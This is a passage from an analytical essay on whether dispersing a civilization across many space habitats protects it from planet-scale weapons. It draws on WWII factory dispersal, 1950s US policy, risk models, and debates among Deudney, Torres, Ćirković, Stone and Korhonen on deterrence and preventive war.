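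Total output rose despite these losses. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) gives 39,807 aircraft for 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. However, German factories had much spare capacity and had usually worked only one shift. Much of the increase also came from plans made before the heaviest raids. Dispersal would have been harder for an economy already working at full capacity.

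The small factories also depended on railways. When Allied bombers wrecked the transport system in late 1944, parts stopped reaching the assembly plants, and in the Survey's words "dispersal defeated itself". Synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to disperse quickly, and their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September.

Hiding factories was much cheaper than burying them. The aircraft maker Messerschmitt compared a forest factory at Gauting with an underground one at Kematen. The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 marks for 60,000 square feet of production space. The underground one cost 4.1 million marks for 27,000 square feet, about 13 times as much per square foot, and was still unfinished after ten months. The forest workers lost 50 hours a month to air raids, while those underground lost none. The Germans built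 only a few forest factories, but the Allies never found the exact location of any of them.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the bombing would have been worthwhile even if its only effect had been to force the industry to disperse. An enemy with a planet-scale weapon could do similar harm without firing it, because people who feared the weapon would pay for dispersal every year.

### American cities in the 1950s

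In 1946 the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller proposed dispersing American cities and industry. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, notes that their plan involved building 20 million houses and that they expected to finish it in ten years. He thinks they greatly underestimated the cost.

The government chose a much cheaper policy. Truman (1951), in *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, limited the program mainly to new and expanding industries, because breaking up established ones might make "the remedy become worse than the ill". Companies that chose dispersed sites would get preference for tax relief, scarce materials, emergency loans and defense contracts. Time's *Spread Out* reported that new defense plants would have to be 10 to 20 miles from industrial centers, and that the order angered Congress, where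 members from industrial states had just defeated a similar proposal.

According to Galison, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief by mid-1955. Companies would have built many of these plants anyway, so the true cost of dispersal was much lower. A committee of steelmakers recommended dispersing a quarter of the country's existing steel capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion.

The hydrogen bomb weakened the case for the whole program. The committee's chairman warned that ten such bombs could destroy three quarters of American steelmaking. In a RAND Corporation study, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, Hitch and Capron (1952) estimated that a 25-megaton bomb would flatten all housing within seven miles and do extensive damage well beyond that, so a factory ten miles outside a city would no longer be safe.

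By one calculation, the United States could have built a dispersed economy by 1960 if it had spent everything it produced beyond current consumption, including the money for new weapons. That economy would have been somewhat smaller than the existing one. The Soviets could also have responded by targeting whichever the Americans had not dispersed, their cities or their basic industries. Bombs were becoming cheap, so the Soviets could easily have built enough to keep up.

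Hitch and Capron preferred to disperse military bases, store enough equipment to fight for a year or two, and strengthen air defenses. They saw dispersal and air defense as complementary, because dispersal raises the number of bombs an attacker must deliver and interceptors reduce the number that arrive. They also wanted the government to stop resisting the existing drift to the suburbs. Ptak (2015) quotes a hearing from about 1960 in which officials acknowledged that "there is no active program of dispersion".

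The greater distances in space would solve the problem of bomb size, but not the problem of cheap weapons. Truman's rule of dispersing new construction would still be useful. A civilization growing by 3 percent a year would double in about 23 years, so if it put everything new in dispersed habitats, half of it would be dispersed by then without anyone having to move.

### How much dispersal is worth buying

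Suppose that each year a concentrated civilization has a chance r of suffering an attack that would end it, and a chance b of ending for some other reason. Dispersal would save it from a share s of those attacks but take a fraction k of its output every year. The civilization lasts 1/(r + b) years on average if it stays concentrated, and 1/((1 − s)r + b) years if it disperses. Dispersal therefore increases its total lifetime output if

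k < s × r / (r + b)

The table assumes that dispersal would save the civilization from nine attacks in ten. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe this century corresponds to a b of about 0.2 percent a year. The last column shows a civilization ten times safer from other dangers.

| Yearly chance of attack | Highest price worth paying, b = 0.2% | Highest price worth paying, b = 0.02% |
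|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.045% of output | 0.45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.45% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 75% |

Dispersal is worth more to a civilization that is otherwise safe, because it has a longer future to lose. People who cared only about those now alive would spend less on it. For someone with 40 years left, a one in 10,000 chance of death each year means an average loss of 0.004 years of life, which might justify spending 0.4 percent of income instead of 4.3 percent.

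By the same reasoning, spending another 1 percent of output is worthwhile only if it cuts the total yearly risk, from attacks and everything else, by more than 1 percent. In the earlier example, an attack has a 1 percent chance of destroying all habitats together and otherwise a 50 percent chance of destroying each one independently. Suppose that each habitat can support itself, that the yearly chance of an attack is one in 10,000, and that b, the yearly risk from everything else, is 0.2 percent. Going from one habitat to three is then worth up to 1.8 percent of output, going from three to seven is worth up to 0.6 percent, and going from ten to a billion is worth only 0.005 percent.

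Nobody knows the yearly chance of attack. If b is 0.2 percent, moving everyone into small habitats would make sense only if that chance were at least about one in 4,000 for a 10 percent loss of output, or one in 1,400 for a 24 percent loss. Including the cost of building the habitats would raise these thresholds. If the chance were one in a million, the rule would still justify spending 0.045 percent of output. For the present world economy that is roughly $50 billion a year, which could pay for work on a few small reserves but not for moving the population.

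## Whether more settlements mean more attackers

The rule for how much to spend on dispersal assumes a fixed yearly chance of attack, but settling more places might change that chance. If dispersal saved a civilization from nine attacks in ten but made attacks ten times as frequent, people would spend money on it and be no safer. Premise 6 therefore also requires that living in many places does not create new attackers.

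### Why settlers might become enemies

Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that people should not colonize space even if they become able to. He favors using it for science, for monitoring arms treaties and for deflecting asteroids, but he expects colonies to bring new and more violent wars. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lists the other dangers Deudney sees. Colonists could turn asteroids into weapons, drop the restraints on dangerous technology, fall under totalitarian rule, grow so different from people on Earth that the two seem alien to each other, and invent things with unforeseen dangers.

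In a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He also thinks war and tyranny would reinforce each other. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, explains the reasoning that a world government would have no outside enemies if only Earth were settled, but colonies would make it one power among several, with a reason to arm itself and suppress dissent.

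Phil (Émile) Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, extended the argument to other star systems in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). Torres argues that settlers would develop into many species with their own politics and religions, too far apart for any common government. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people with no ruler to keep the peace would live in a constant state of war, and Torres expects the same of civilizations. Even between wars, they would live in fear of each other. In an essay for *Nautilus*, Torres concluded that colonization could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

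Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that to control a territory, a government needs its messages to arrive there within about three months and its army within about six. Gottlieb concludes that a government could control a region reaching about six light-months from its capital. That is generous, because it assumes that troops travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, they would cover only 18 light-days in six months, which is far enough to reach all the sun's planets but no other star.

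Because of these limits, dispersing habitats between stars lets them dodge a beam but makes them impossible to govern. A government could keep the peace within one planetary system, but habitats there can hardly dodge.

### How likely they are to fight

Milan Ćirković expects advanced civilizations to stay compact, but in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) he defends settlement against Torres's picture of universal conflict. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives come from natural selection, and that digital minds or redesigned people would no longer have these traits. Such beings might still disagree about goals and ideologies, but he thinks anyone who predicts perpetual war has to show that these disagreements would cause it.

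He weakens this point when he discusses superintelligences with strange goals. He argues that one that wanted to build spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is also a kind of selection among whole civilizations, and it favors those that expand.

His practical arguments are stronger. Invaders from another star would have only what they brought with them against the industry of a whole planetary system. Losing defenders could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Even if settlers occupied 99 percent of the Milky Way's stars, about a billion would still be free, so few would have a reason to fight over one. People who wanted to spread a creed could do it far more easily by radio.

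But these arguments mainly concern conquest. An attacker who only wanted to remove a threat would not need to send an army or leave anything intact. Even a digital mind with no aggressive instincts might conclude that striking first was safer.

Ćirković also dismisses Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years or more and about 6×10^50 joules, which is what converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy would release. But as with planets, killing the inhabitants takes far less energy. The galaxy-scale laser described earlier could attack every planetary system in the Milky Way with about one two-thousandth as much.

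The number of possible wars depends on how many societies can reach each other and have something to fight about. Nineteen societies form 171 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. If any pair could go to war, each society's danger would grow with the number of societies. Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that distant settlements would have little reason to fight, just as Bolivia and Bhutan hardly deal with each other and so do not go to war. If each society could quarrel only with its ten nearest neighbors, its danger would stay the same however many others there were, but weapons that worked across a galaxy would remove this protection.

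Ćirković points out that people will also diverge on Earth, through technologies that alter bodies and minds, and that enemies on Earth can reach each other much more easily. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity everywhere. Ćirković finds that conclusion repugnant and notes that history's worst atrocities, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. He adds that staying on Earth would not protect people if aliens existed, because a single planet would be an easy target for an aggressive civilization.

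Gottlieb takes a position between Deudney and Ćirković. He compares each danger with what would happen if people stayed on Earth. He argues that superintelligence and the technology for altering human bodies would probably arrive anyway, and that isolated outposts for testing AI, like those Garrett proposed, might make it safer to develop. He also suggests that bases across the solar system could deflect natural asteroids sooner, which might offset the risk of somebody using one as a weapon.

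This last suggestion has little numerical support. Ćirković cites the traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has about a one in 100 million chance of striking in any year, or one in a million per century. Bases could remove at most that much risk, so settlement would make asteroids more dangerous overall if it raised the chance of a deliberate extinction-level strike by more than one in a million per century.

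Gottlieb takes the danger of divergence more seriously. He discusses *The Expanse*, a series of novels in which people born in the asteroid belt bombard the Earth, and concedes that "there really may be an issue here". If he had to choose, he would favor settling space, but without much confidence.

### Former colonies

Two papers from 2026 agree that a home planet would lose control of distant colonies but draw opposite conclusions. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, proposes that people stay on Earth and protect it with enormous machines, including a sunshade and an artificial sun. He argues that messages to settlers around another star would take years, and that the settlers could stop answering. After a few million years, their descendants might return with better weapons and wipe out the people on Earth. Harry accepts that spreading out protects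 a civilization from a single astronomical disaster, but he thinks fragmentation is more dangerous because astronomers can predict such disasters, while nobody can predict how a civilization will develop. If people must migrate, he argues, they should all go together.

However, a danger that is hard to predict can still be small. Harry's plan also keeps everyone in one place, where, by his account, a failure of the sunshade would kill all life on the surface within hours. He hopes that people would not sabotage machines that kept them alive, but an attacker who lived elsewhere would not have that reason to hold back.

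Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He expects colonies to escape the home planet's control almost immediately and their inhabitants to become better suited to space than the people at home. The home planet could then no longer win a war against the colonies on its own, so it would have to cooperate. Civilizations that defended each other would outlast hostile ones, which would become a "rare statistical anomaly". The allies would not need weapons in peacetime, because they could build them once an aggressor appeared.

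That might work against a slow conqueror. But a relativistic projectile from the nearest star would leave only months to build them, and allies in other systems would not hear about the attack for years. The rarity of such attackers is also less reassuring when there are many societies. If one society in a million were hostile and able to destroy all the others, a million societies would probably include one.

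### When one society is enough

Jordan Stone made this point in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Suppose each of N independent societies has a chance q per century of starting a catastrophe that nothing can stop, whether on purpose or by accident. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would be one. The chance that at least one society does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If a million societies each have an independent one in a million chance of launching an attack in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The chance of getting through ten centuries without an attack is about one in 22,000.

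Toby Ord, quoted in Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), concludes that settlement lowers the existential risk from disasters that strike one place at a time, because people elsewhere survive, but raises the risk from disasters that nobody can stop, because more societies can start one. If a civilization settled 100 billion star systems, each system's chance of starting an unstoppable disaster would have to be less than about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk below 1 percent per century.

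A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose each society also has a chance p per century of dying out separately, and that the survivors replace all the lost societies by the start of the next century. The chance of losing everyone in a given century is then

1 − (1 − q)^N × (1 − p^N)

When both risks are small, this is approximately qN + p^N. The table uses p = 0.5 and q = one in a million. In the last column, a catastrophe destroys only the society that starts it.

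| Independent societies | All die separately | Somebody starts an unstoppable catastrophe | Total chance of losing everyone | Total if harm stays local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.001% | 0.099% | 0.098% |
| 19 | 0.0002% | 0.0019% | 0.0021% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% | 1% | practically zero |
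| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% | practically zero |

The combined risk is lowest at 19 societies. After that, each new society adds more danger than it removes. The best number is approximately

N = ln(ln(1/p)/q) / ln(1/p)

The best number of societies depends heavily on how often they die separately. If only one in ten does so per century, the best number is 6, and if 99 in 100 do, it is about 917. The chance that a society starts a catastrophe, q, affects the best number less but greatly affects the risk. If q were a thousand times smaller, the best number would rise only from 19 to 29, while the lowest possible risk would fall almost 700-fold.

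The result holds only if the societies are independent and the catastrophe is unstoppable. When harm stays local, every additional society makes the civilization safer. This is nearly true even if each catastrophe also destroys the 99 nearest societies. A million societies would then suffer about one catastrophe per century, which would destroy 0.01 percent of them. If a catastrophe could spread to all million societies but the others stopped 999 in 1,000, the chance of losing everyone in a century would be 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent.

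Much therefore depends on whether any catastrophe is unstoppable. Stone puts the chance that some danger can destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". In an earlier essay, Stone expected attackers to have the advantage in wars between star systems, but in the 2026 essay he leans toward the defenders. If defenders do have the advantage, an ordinary war would belong in the last column of the table, but vacuum decay would not.

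### Limiting power, independence or numbers

Stone argues that an unstoppable catastrophe becomes inevitable only when societies are powerful, independent and numerous, so a civilization could protect itself by changing any one of these conditions.

A governing authority could limit power by forbidding any society to own enough resources to start such a catastrophe. Depending on the physics, the limit might be one star or a million, and people could live as they liked below it. But societies could secretly combine their resources, so somebody would have to watch their communications and borders. Stone worries that this conflicts with free will.

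The limit would also fail against dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating machines. To prevent planet-scale weapons, it would have to be extremely low. Stopping a society from saving up the energy of the Chicxulub impact over a century would require a limit of about 1.3×10^14 watts, roughly six times humanity's present energy use. A limit that low would rule out much of what people might want to do in space.

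A common enforcer could impose such limits if it had more resources than anyone else. Stone suggests that a council might oversee it, but acknowledges that it could become corrupt, change its values or start a catastrophe itself. If equal societies enforced the limits together, nobody would have so much power, but a few that disagreed could combine their resources and break them. Stone also quotes a proposal for monitors that only raise an alarm and immediately delete everything irrelevant. These monitors would be less useful to a tyrant than an armed enforcer, but somebody would still have to respond to the alarm in time.

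Forethought proposes putting a guardian in every settlement as an enforcer, because punishment from a distance would come too late. News of a crime in one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next. Each guardian could overrule everyone in its settlement and would let no new probe leave without a guardian of its own. It would also protect property and prevent mass suffering, but otherwise leave people to govern themselves.

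Even this limited role would require extensive surveillance, probably including every large industrial facility. Forethought also warns that badly chosen rules might become permanent. It would probably oppose the plan if developers could not guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the agreed rules. It suggests that the guardians might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had cut the settled galaxies off from each other, but the inhabitants would have to live under them for billions of years before that happened.

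If advanced societies all came to agree that nobody should risk everyone's life, they would be much less likely to start a catastrophe, and no force would be needed. Stone considers this one of the best reasons for optimism. Societies that reached this agreement on their own would lose no freedom, but nobody can count on that happening. A civilization could try to arrange it by putting the same AI in charge of every star system, or by sending out moral updates from one center. A single mistake could then affect everyone, and the inhabitants would have little room to disagree. Stone notes that if identical programs ran every system, the chance of catastrophe would be close to either zero or one.

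The remaining option is to have few independent societies. People could stay in the solar system, send out only machines to gather resources, or live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. All of these would restrict people's freedom to leave and start a new society. Machines clever enough to run a distant star system might also become independent actors. And if there are aliens, restricting human settlement would not limit their numbers. Stone suggests looking for a number of colonies large enough to survive local disasters and small enough to coordinate, but does not favor any one plan.

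### Many habitats under few governments

People can be physically dispersed without being politically independent. A billion habitats under one government give an attacker a billion targets, but the government may be able to stop all of them from building planet-scale weapons. Cold backup stores add copies of the civilization without adding potential attackers, because the people inside cannot start a war until they are woken.

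Crawford proposes a federation covering the solar system. Colonies would govern themselves, while the federation kept the peace between them and guaranteed their people's rights. His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 with only one civil war. New colonies would belong to the federation from the start, so they would not become the outside threat that Deudney expects to push the Earth toward tyranny. Federal guarantees might also protect colonists from local rulers who controlled their air.

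Crawford points out that a radio message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. Sending police or troops would be much slower, since present-day spacecraft take years to reach Pluto. The federation would need far faster ships or local forces, which might side with the colony they were meant to police.

It would also need a world government on Earth first. Deudney doubts that people who cannot overcome international rivalry on Earth will do so in space. Crawford replies that people need to overcome this rivalry anyway, to deal with nuclear weapons and other global dangers. He accepts that federations cannot guarantee against tyranny and says an autocracy could still emerge in the United States.

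A single government might be a common cause of failure for all its habitats. Suppose that each government has a 1 percent chance per century of a failure that kills everyone under it, and a one in a million chance of starting a catastrophe that nothing can stop. With a billion habitats under one government, the chance of losing everyone is about 1 percent per century. It falls to 0.01 percent with two governments and to 0.0004 percent with three, which is about a fifth of the lowest total in the table. Adding a fourth does not help. These figures assume that the governments fail independently and do not destroy each other.

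The governments would also have to control their own people. If each of a billion habitats had a one in a million chance per century of trying to start an unstoppable catastrophe, there would be about a thousand attempts each century. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the governments would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000. That would take the kind of close surveillance of every habitat that a tyrant would want.

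AI systems could do much of the watching, but the earlier trade-off between identical and varied guardians would also apply to them. A partial solution is to install three different designs everywhere and let them act only when at least two agree, as engineers already do in safety-critical machines. If each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is about one in 3,400, however many places use them. The flaws might not be independent, though, if the same developers or the same earlier AI designed all three.

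Shared instructions are another weakness. Forethought wants its guardians to receive updates from legitimate authorities about newly discovered dangers. Anyone able to forge an update could turn every guardian against the people around it. Requiring the inhabitants to approve each update would reduce this danger, but it would let a hostile society refuse the rules meant to restrain it.

Within a planetary system, a government could at least see the habitats it had to police. Habitats that left their star and moved at random to escape beams would also escape the police, whose ships and weapons would have the same targeting lag as an attacker's. Only a guardian on board could stay with them. The inhabitants could not overrule this guardian, and people light-years away would have helped write the rules it enforced.

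## Whether survival makes the weapon pointless

A civilization whose habitats are at peace with each other may still have enemies elsewhere. Premise 5 is that an attacker who cannot destroy the whole civilization gains too little to justify attacking, but whether this is true depends on what the attacker wants.

### Four aims

Extermination is the hardest aim, because the attacker must destroy every group of habitats that could rebuild. Suppose it wants a 99 percent chance of leaving no survivors among a billion self-sufficient habitats. Each habitat can then have at most about a one in 100 billion chance of escaping. If every shot has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying its target, six shots per habitat are enough. But extra shots don't help against habitats the attacker never found, and if it overlooks one in a million, a thousand survive.

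For conquest, the attacker needs the defenders to surrender while there is still something to take. Suppose a captured habitat is worth what it would cost to build, and destroying one costs R times as much, where R is the exchange ratio. If the defenders surrender after losing a share f of their habitats, the attacker makes a profit only if

f < 1/(1 + R)

With the one-tonne homing projectiles described earlier, R is 16, so the attacker comes out ahead only if the defenders give up before losing 6 percent of their habitats. With the worst-case ratio of 0.016 for NASA's wheel, the attacker could destroy 98 percent and still come out ahead. An attacker who wants only the star and the raw material loses nothing by destroying all of the habitats.

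An attacker can cripple a rival even if most of its people survive. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had to decide how much damage American retaliation should be able to do. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, he described the goal as leaving the attacker's society no longer viable. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first set the requirement at 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two thirds of Soviet industry, then lowered it to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. Two of his aides, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the lower figures his "judgment", so they are a rough guide to what would ruin a society.

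Coercion takes even less destruction. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a paper on whether alien civilizations would attack each other, estimates that the prospect of losing 1 to 10 percent of everything is enough to deter a civilization from attacking. The estimate starts from a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities held 7.9 percent of the country's population. Forcing people to hand something over is usually harder than deterring them from attacking, so an attacker might have to threaten greater losses, depending on what it demands.

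| Aim | What the attacker must destroy or threaten | Out of a billion equal habitats |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | Every group able to rebuild | Practically all |
| Conquest at a profit, if R is 16 | Enough to force surrender, but under 6 percent | Under 60 million |
| Crippling a rival | A quarter of the people and half of industry | 250 to 500 million |
| Coercion | A credible threat to 1 to 10 percent | 10 to 100 million |

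These numbers fall sharply if habitats differ in size as cities do. Under Zipf's law, the 115 largest of a billion habitats would hold a quarter of the population, and the five largest would hold a tenth.

An attacker that cannot exterminate the population can therefore still coerce it. A high exchange ratio does little to prevent this, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If the habitats govern themselves, the attacker can also threaten them one at a time, and the people in each would face total loss.

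Hiding gives better protection, since an attacker cannot aim at habitats it has not found. Distance helps too, because a demand sent from Andromeda would not get an answer for five million years. Coercion is most practical within one planetary system, where replies take hours and habitats can hardly dodge.

### Whether war pays

Beren Millidge argues that in a war between two mature galaxy-scale civilizations, the attacker would lose more than it could gain by settling what remained of the defender's galaxy. He expects such a war to last millions or even billions of years and to leave both sides permanently poorer. The attacker would have to keep firing for millions of years before it saw what its first strike had done. He writes that even a machine that wanted only paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it invaded its neighbors.

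This claim depends on how far ahead the attacker looks. Suppose it devotes a tenth of its galaxy's output to the war for five million years, which is how long it must wait to see the results of its first beams. It would use the equivalent of 500,000 years of full output. If it won a similar galaxy and used it for a billion years, it would gain 2,000 times that amount, so even a one in 2,000 chance of victory would justify the war. The attacker would need about a one in 50 chance if there were also a one in five chance that the defender would retaliate by permanently destroying a tenth of its output. Millidge considers the complete destruction of a prepared civilization extremely unlikely. His conclusion therefore rests more on the small chance of victory and the danger of retaliation than on the output needed for weapons.

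He allows two exceptions. First, an attacker that hates the defender, or has an ideological reason to destroy it, may fight even if it loses more than it gains, and could keep up a bombardment indefinitely with a small but noticeable share of its energy. Second, a young civilization that still lives around its stars, on predictable orbits, can be destroyed in a first strike with few resources.

A more serious objection is that he assumes the opponents are roughly equal. Suppose the attacker's output is k times the defender's, and the defender spends half its output on replacing lost habitats. If the attacker spends more than R/(2k) of its output, it destroys habitats faster than the defender can replace them.

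| Attacker's output compared with the defender's | Share the attacker must spend if R = 1.6 | Share if R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | Impossible (800%) |
| 10 times | 8% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 0.08% | 0.8% |

An attacker with a thousand times the defender's output can wear down a well-protected civilization using less than 1 percent of its own output, provided it can keep finding the habitats. It still spends 16 times as much as the defender on every habitat it destroys, so conquest remains unprofitable. But an attacker motivated by fear or hatred is not seeking profit, and it can easily sustain the war.

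Civilizations that meet before either is mature seem likely to differ greatly. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. *How to make the future better* points out that, within one planetary system, whoever seizes the unclaimed resources could gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight.

Millidge's civilizations have already developed every possible technology, so extra age gives no advantage. They could still differ in territory, and a civilization with a thousand galaxies would have a thousandfold advantage over one with a single galaxy. But most of its weapons would have to come from much farther away than Andromeda, and the longer lag would raise R.

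### First strikes and retaliation

A state may attack a rival out of fear even if it doesn't want anything the rival has. Gwern's *Colder Wars* compares space with the early Cold War, when some American strategists wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Gwern thinks the temptation to strike first would be even stronger in space.

The Cold War powers avoided this outcome because each could retaliate after being hit. Gwern doubts that retaliation would work in space, since the victim might not know who attacked. Investigators could trace a nuclear bomb by its fallout, but an attacker in space could throw a rock taken from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, or from a third civilization, which would then suffer the retaliation.

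The argument that an attacker could stay anonymous is good for slow asteroids but much weaker for fast weapons. A projectile travelling at 90 percent of light speed can hardly bend its path if its thrusters can change its sideways speed by only one kilometre a second. Habitats in several places could measure that path and, if it began at the nearest star, trace it to within about one Earth-sun distance of the launch site. A beam also points back to its source. Redirected asteroids conceal their owner best, but mobile habitats can also avoid them most easily. An attacker could still hide its identity by building a launcher far from home.

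Korhonen reaches the opposite conclusion from the same Cold War history. He considers a civilization that attacks another only because it might become dangerous. His analysis rests on seven assumptions:

- Civilizations weigh risks against benefits and do not act at random.
- One that has no need to fear retaliation has little reason to destroy others.
- Technology eventually stops making habitats much less vulnerable.
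- No defense is certain to stop everything.
- No attack is certain to destroy everything.
- Civilizations may be unable to verify each other's peaceful intentions.
- Nothing travels faster than light.

He leaves out accidents and attacks driven by xenophobia or ideology, although he thinks that deterrence would probably work on irrational aggressors too.

To escape punishment, the attacker must identify all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no other civilization respond. If these four things have chances P₁ to P₄, the chance of punishment is

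1 − P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄

If an attacker must destroy four targets to avoid retaliation, and its chances against each are independent, being 95 percent sure of destroying each one leaves an 18.5 percent chance of retaliation. Being 90 percent sure leaves a 34 percent chance. To reduce the chance to 1 percent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of destroying each target.

Korhonen doubts that anyone could be so confident. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. By then the victim might have built habitats in the outer reaches of its planetary system or sent ships to other stars. The attacker might also have misjudged its target from the start. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees sailing boats off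 a modern resort and concludes that his galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilization might also pretend to be weak to draw out aggressors.

He also argues that a few survivors can become a threat again. By his figures, 5,000 people growing at 1 percent a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. Growth at 1 percent would actually take about 1,420 years, and the 700-year figure requires 2 percent. Either period is short for an attacker who wanted permanent safety. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but this would make the attack more expensive and less certain.

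The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker, because it assumes that every failed attack brings retaliation. Korhonen acknowledges that survivors might lack the means to retaliate, or stay quiet to avoid a second attack. The harm from retaliation also depends on how the attacker's population is distributed. If everyone lives on one planet, an 18.5 percent chance of a planet-killing counterattack means an expected loss of 18.5 percent of the population, above the 1 to 10 percent that Korhonen considers enough for deterrence.

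A dispersed attacker has much less to fear from retaliation. If it were as rich as the victim, and the victim spent all its wealth on revenge at an exchange ratio of 16, the attacker would lose about 6 percent of its habitats. If it were a thousand times richer, it would lose about 0.006 percent. Dispersal protects attackers as well as victims, so it weakens the deterrent that Korhonen's argument relies on.

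Dispersal may also weaken the motive for attacking. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous civilization is one that can reach other stars but still lives around a single one, since its leaders know how easily they could lose everything. People spread over many habitats have less reason to panic about a neighbor. This would not restrain an attacker motivated by hatred.

Much of the disagreement arises because the victims in Gwern's scenario all live on a planet, while Korhonen expects some people to be elsewhere. Korhonen's argument is therefore stronger once dispersal is well under way, but Gwern's applies until then.

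### Striking before dispersal is finished

A rival that could destroy a civilization today, but not after it disperses, has a reason to attack soon. Korhonen notes that American planners once reasoned this way. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed deliberately bringing about a war before the Soviet Union could build enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. Korhonen compares any hostile aliens listening to the Earth today with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb.

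Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* why two sides may fight even when both know a peaceful division would leave them better off. If power is about to shift quickly, the side gaining power cannot bind itself to honor the current bargain later.

A simple version of his model shows how this applies to dispersal. Suppose two powers share a fixed stock of resources, and a war would destroy a fraction d of it and give the rest to the winner. The rival would win with probability p₁ now and p₂ after the other side has dispersed. Fighting now is worth p₁(1 − d) to the rival. If it waits, the dispersed civilization will fight before it accepts less than (1 − p₂)(1 − d), so the rival can hope for at most 1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − d). If the transition is short, so that what happens during it matters little, the rival does better by attacking now when

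p₁ − p₂ > d/(1 − d)

If war destroys a fifth of the resources, the rival does better by attacking now than by waiting when dispersal would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose dispersal would cut that chance from 90 to 10 percent. For the rival, attacking now is worth 72 percent of the resources, and waiting is worth at most 28 percent. The dispersing civilization could promise the rival three quarters of the resources, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe.

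*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. Dispersing habitats slowly might therefore not prevent war, even if it makes each year's shift too small to fight over.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a side that is growing stronger does not reassure its rival by limiting its own future strength, as countries do when they create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs. A civilization could likewise build unarmed habitats and invite inspectors. But inspecting habitats that rely on hiding and moving at random would reveal where they are. The MX missile's planners had a similar problem when they designed shelters that could be opened to view by Soviet satellites.

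Secrecy about habitats could itself provoke an attack. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty can cause a preventive war even when no shift in power is under way. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration launched believing that Iraq had a nuclear program. A rival might mistake an asteroid mine for the start of a dispersal program, or suspect hidden habitats that do not exist.

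The threatened civilization may itself attack. Powell points out that deterring an enemy forever can cost more than trying to eliminate it. If living in small habitats cost 10 percent of output every year, people might prefer a war that they expected to end the threat at a cost of 5 percent of their future output.

### Self-replicating industry

Advanced AI could shorten the vulnerable period by running factories that build more factories. The table shows how many years it would take to grow from one habitat to a billion at different growth rates. Because of the targeting lag, only attackers within half that number of light-years could see the first habitat and strike before the work was finished.

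| Growth in the number of habitats | Time to reach a billion | Attackers who could respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 700 years | Within 350 light-years |
| Doubling every year | 30 years | Within 15 light-years |
| Doubling every month | 2.5 years | Within 1.2 light-years |

No other star is within 1.2 light-years of the sun. If industry could double every month without running short of material or energy, dispersal would be complete before an attacker at even the nearest star could react to it. But an attacker who had already decided to destroy the Earth could strike before the first habitat was built.

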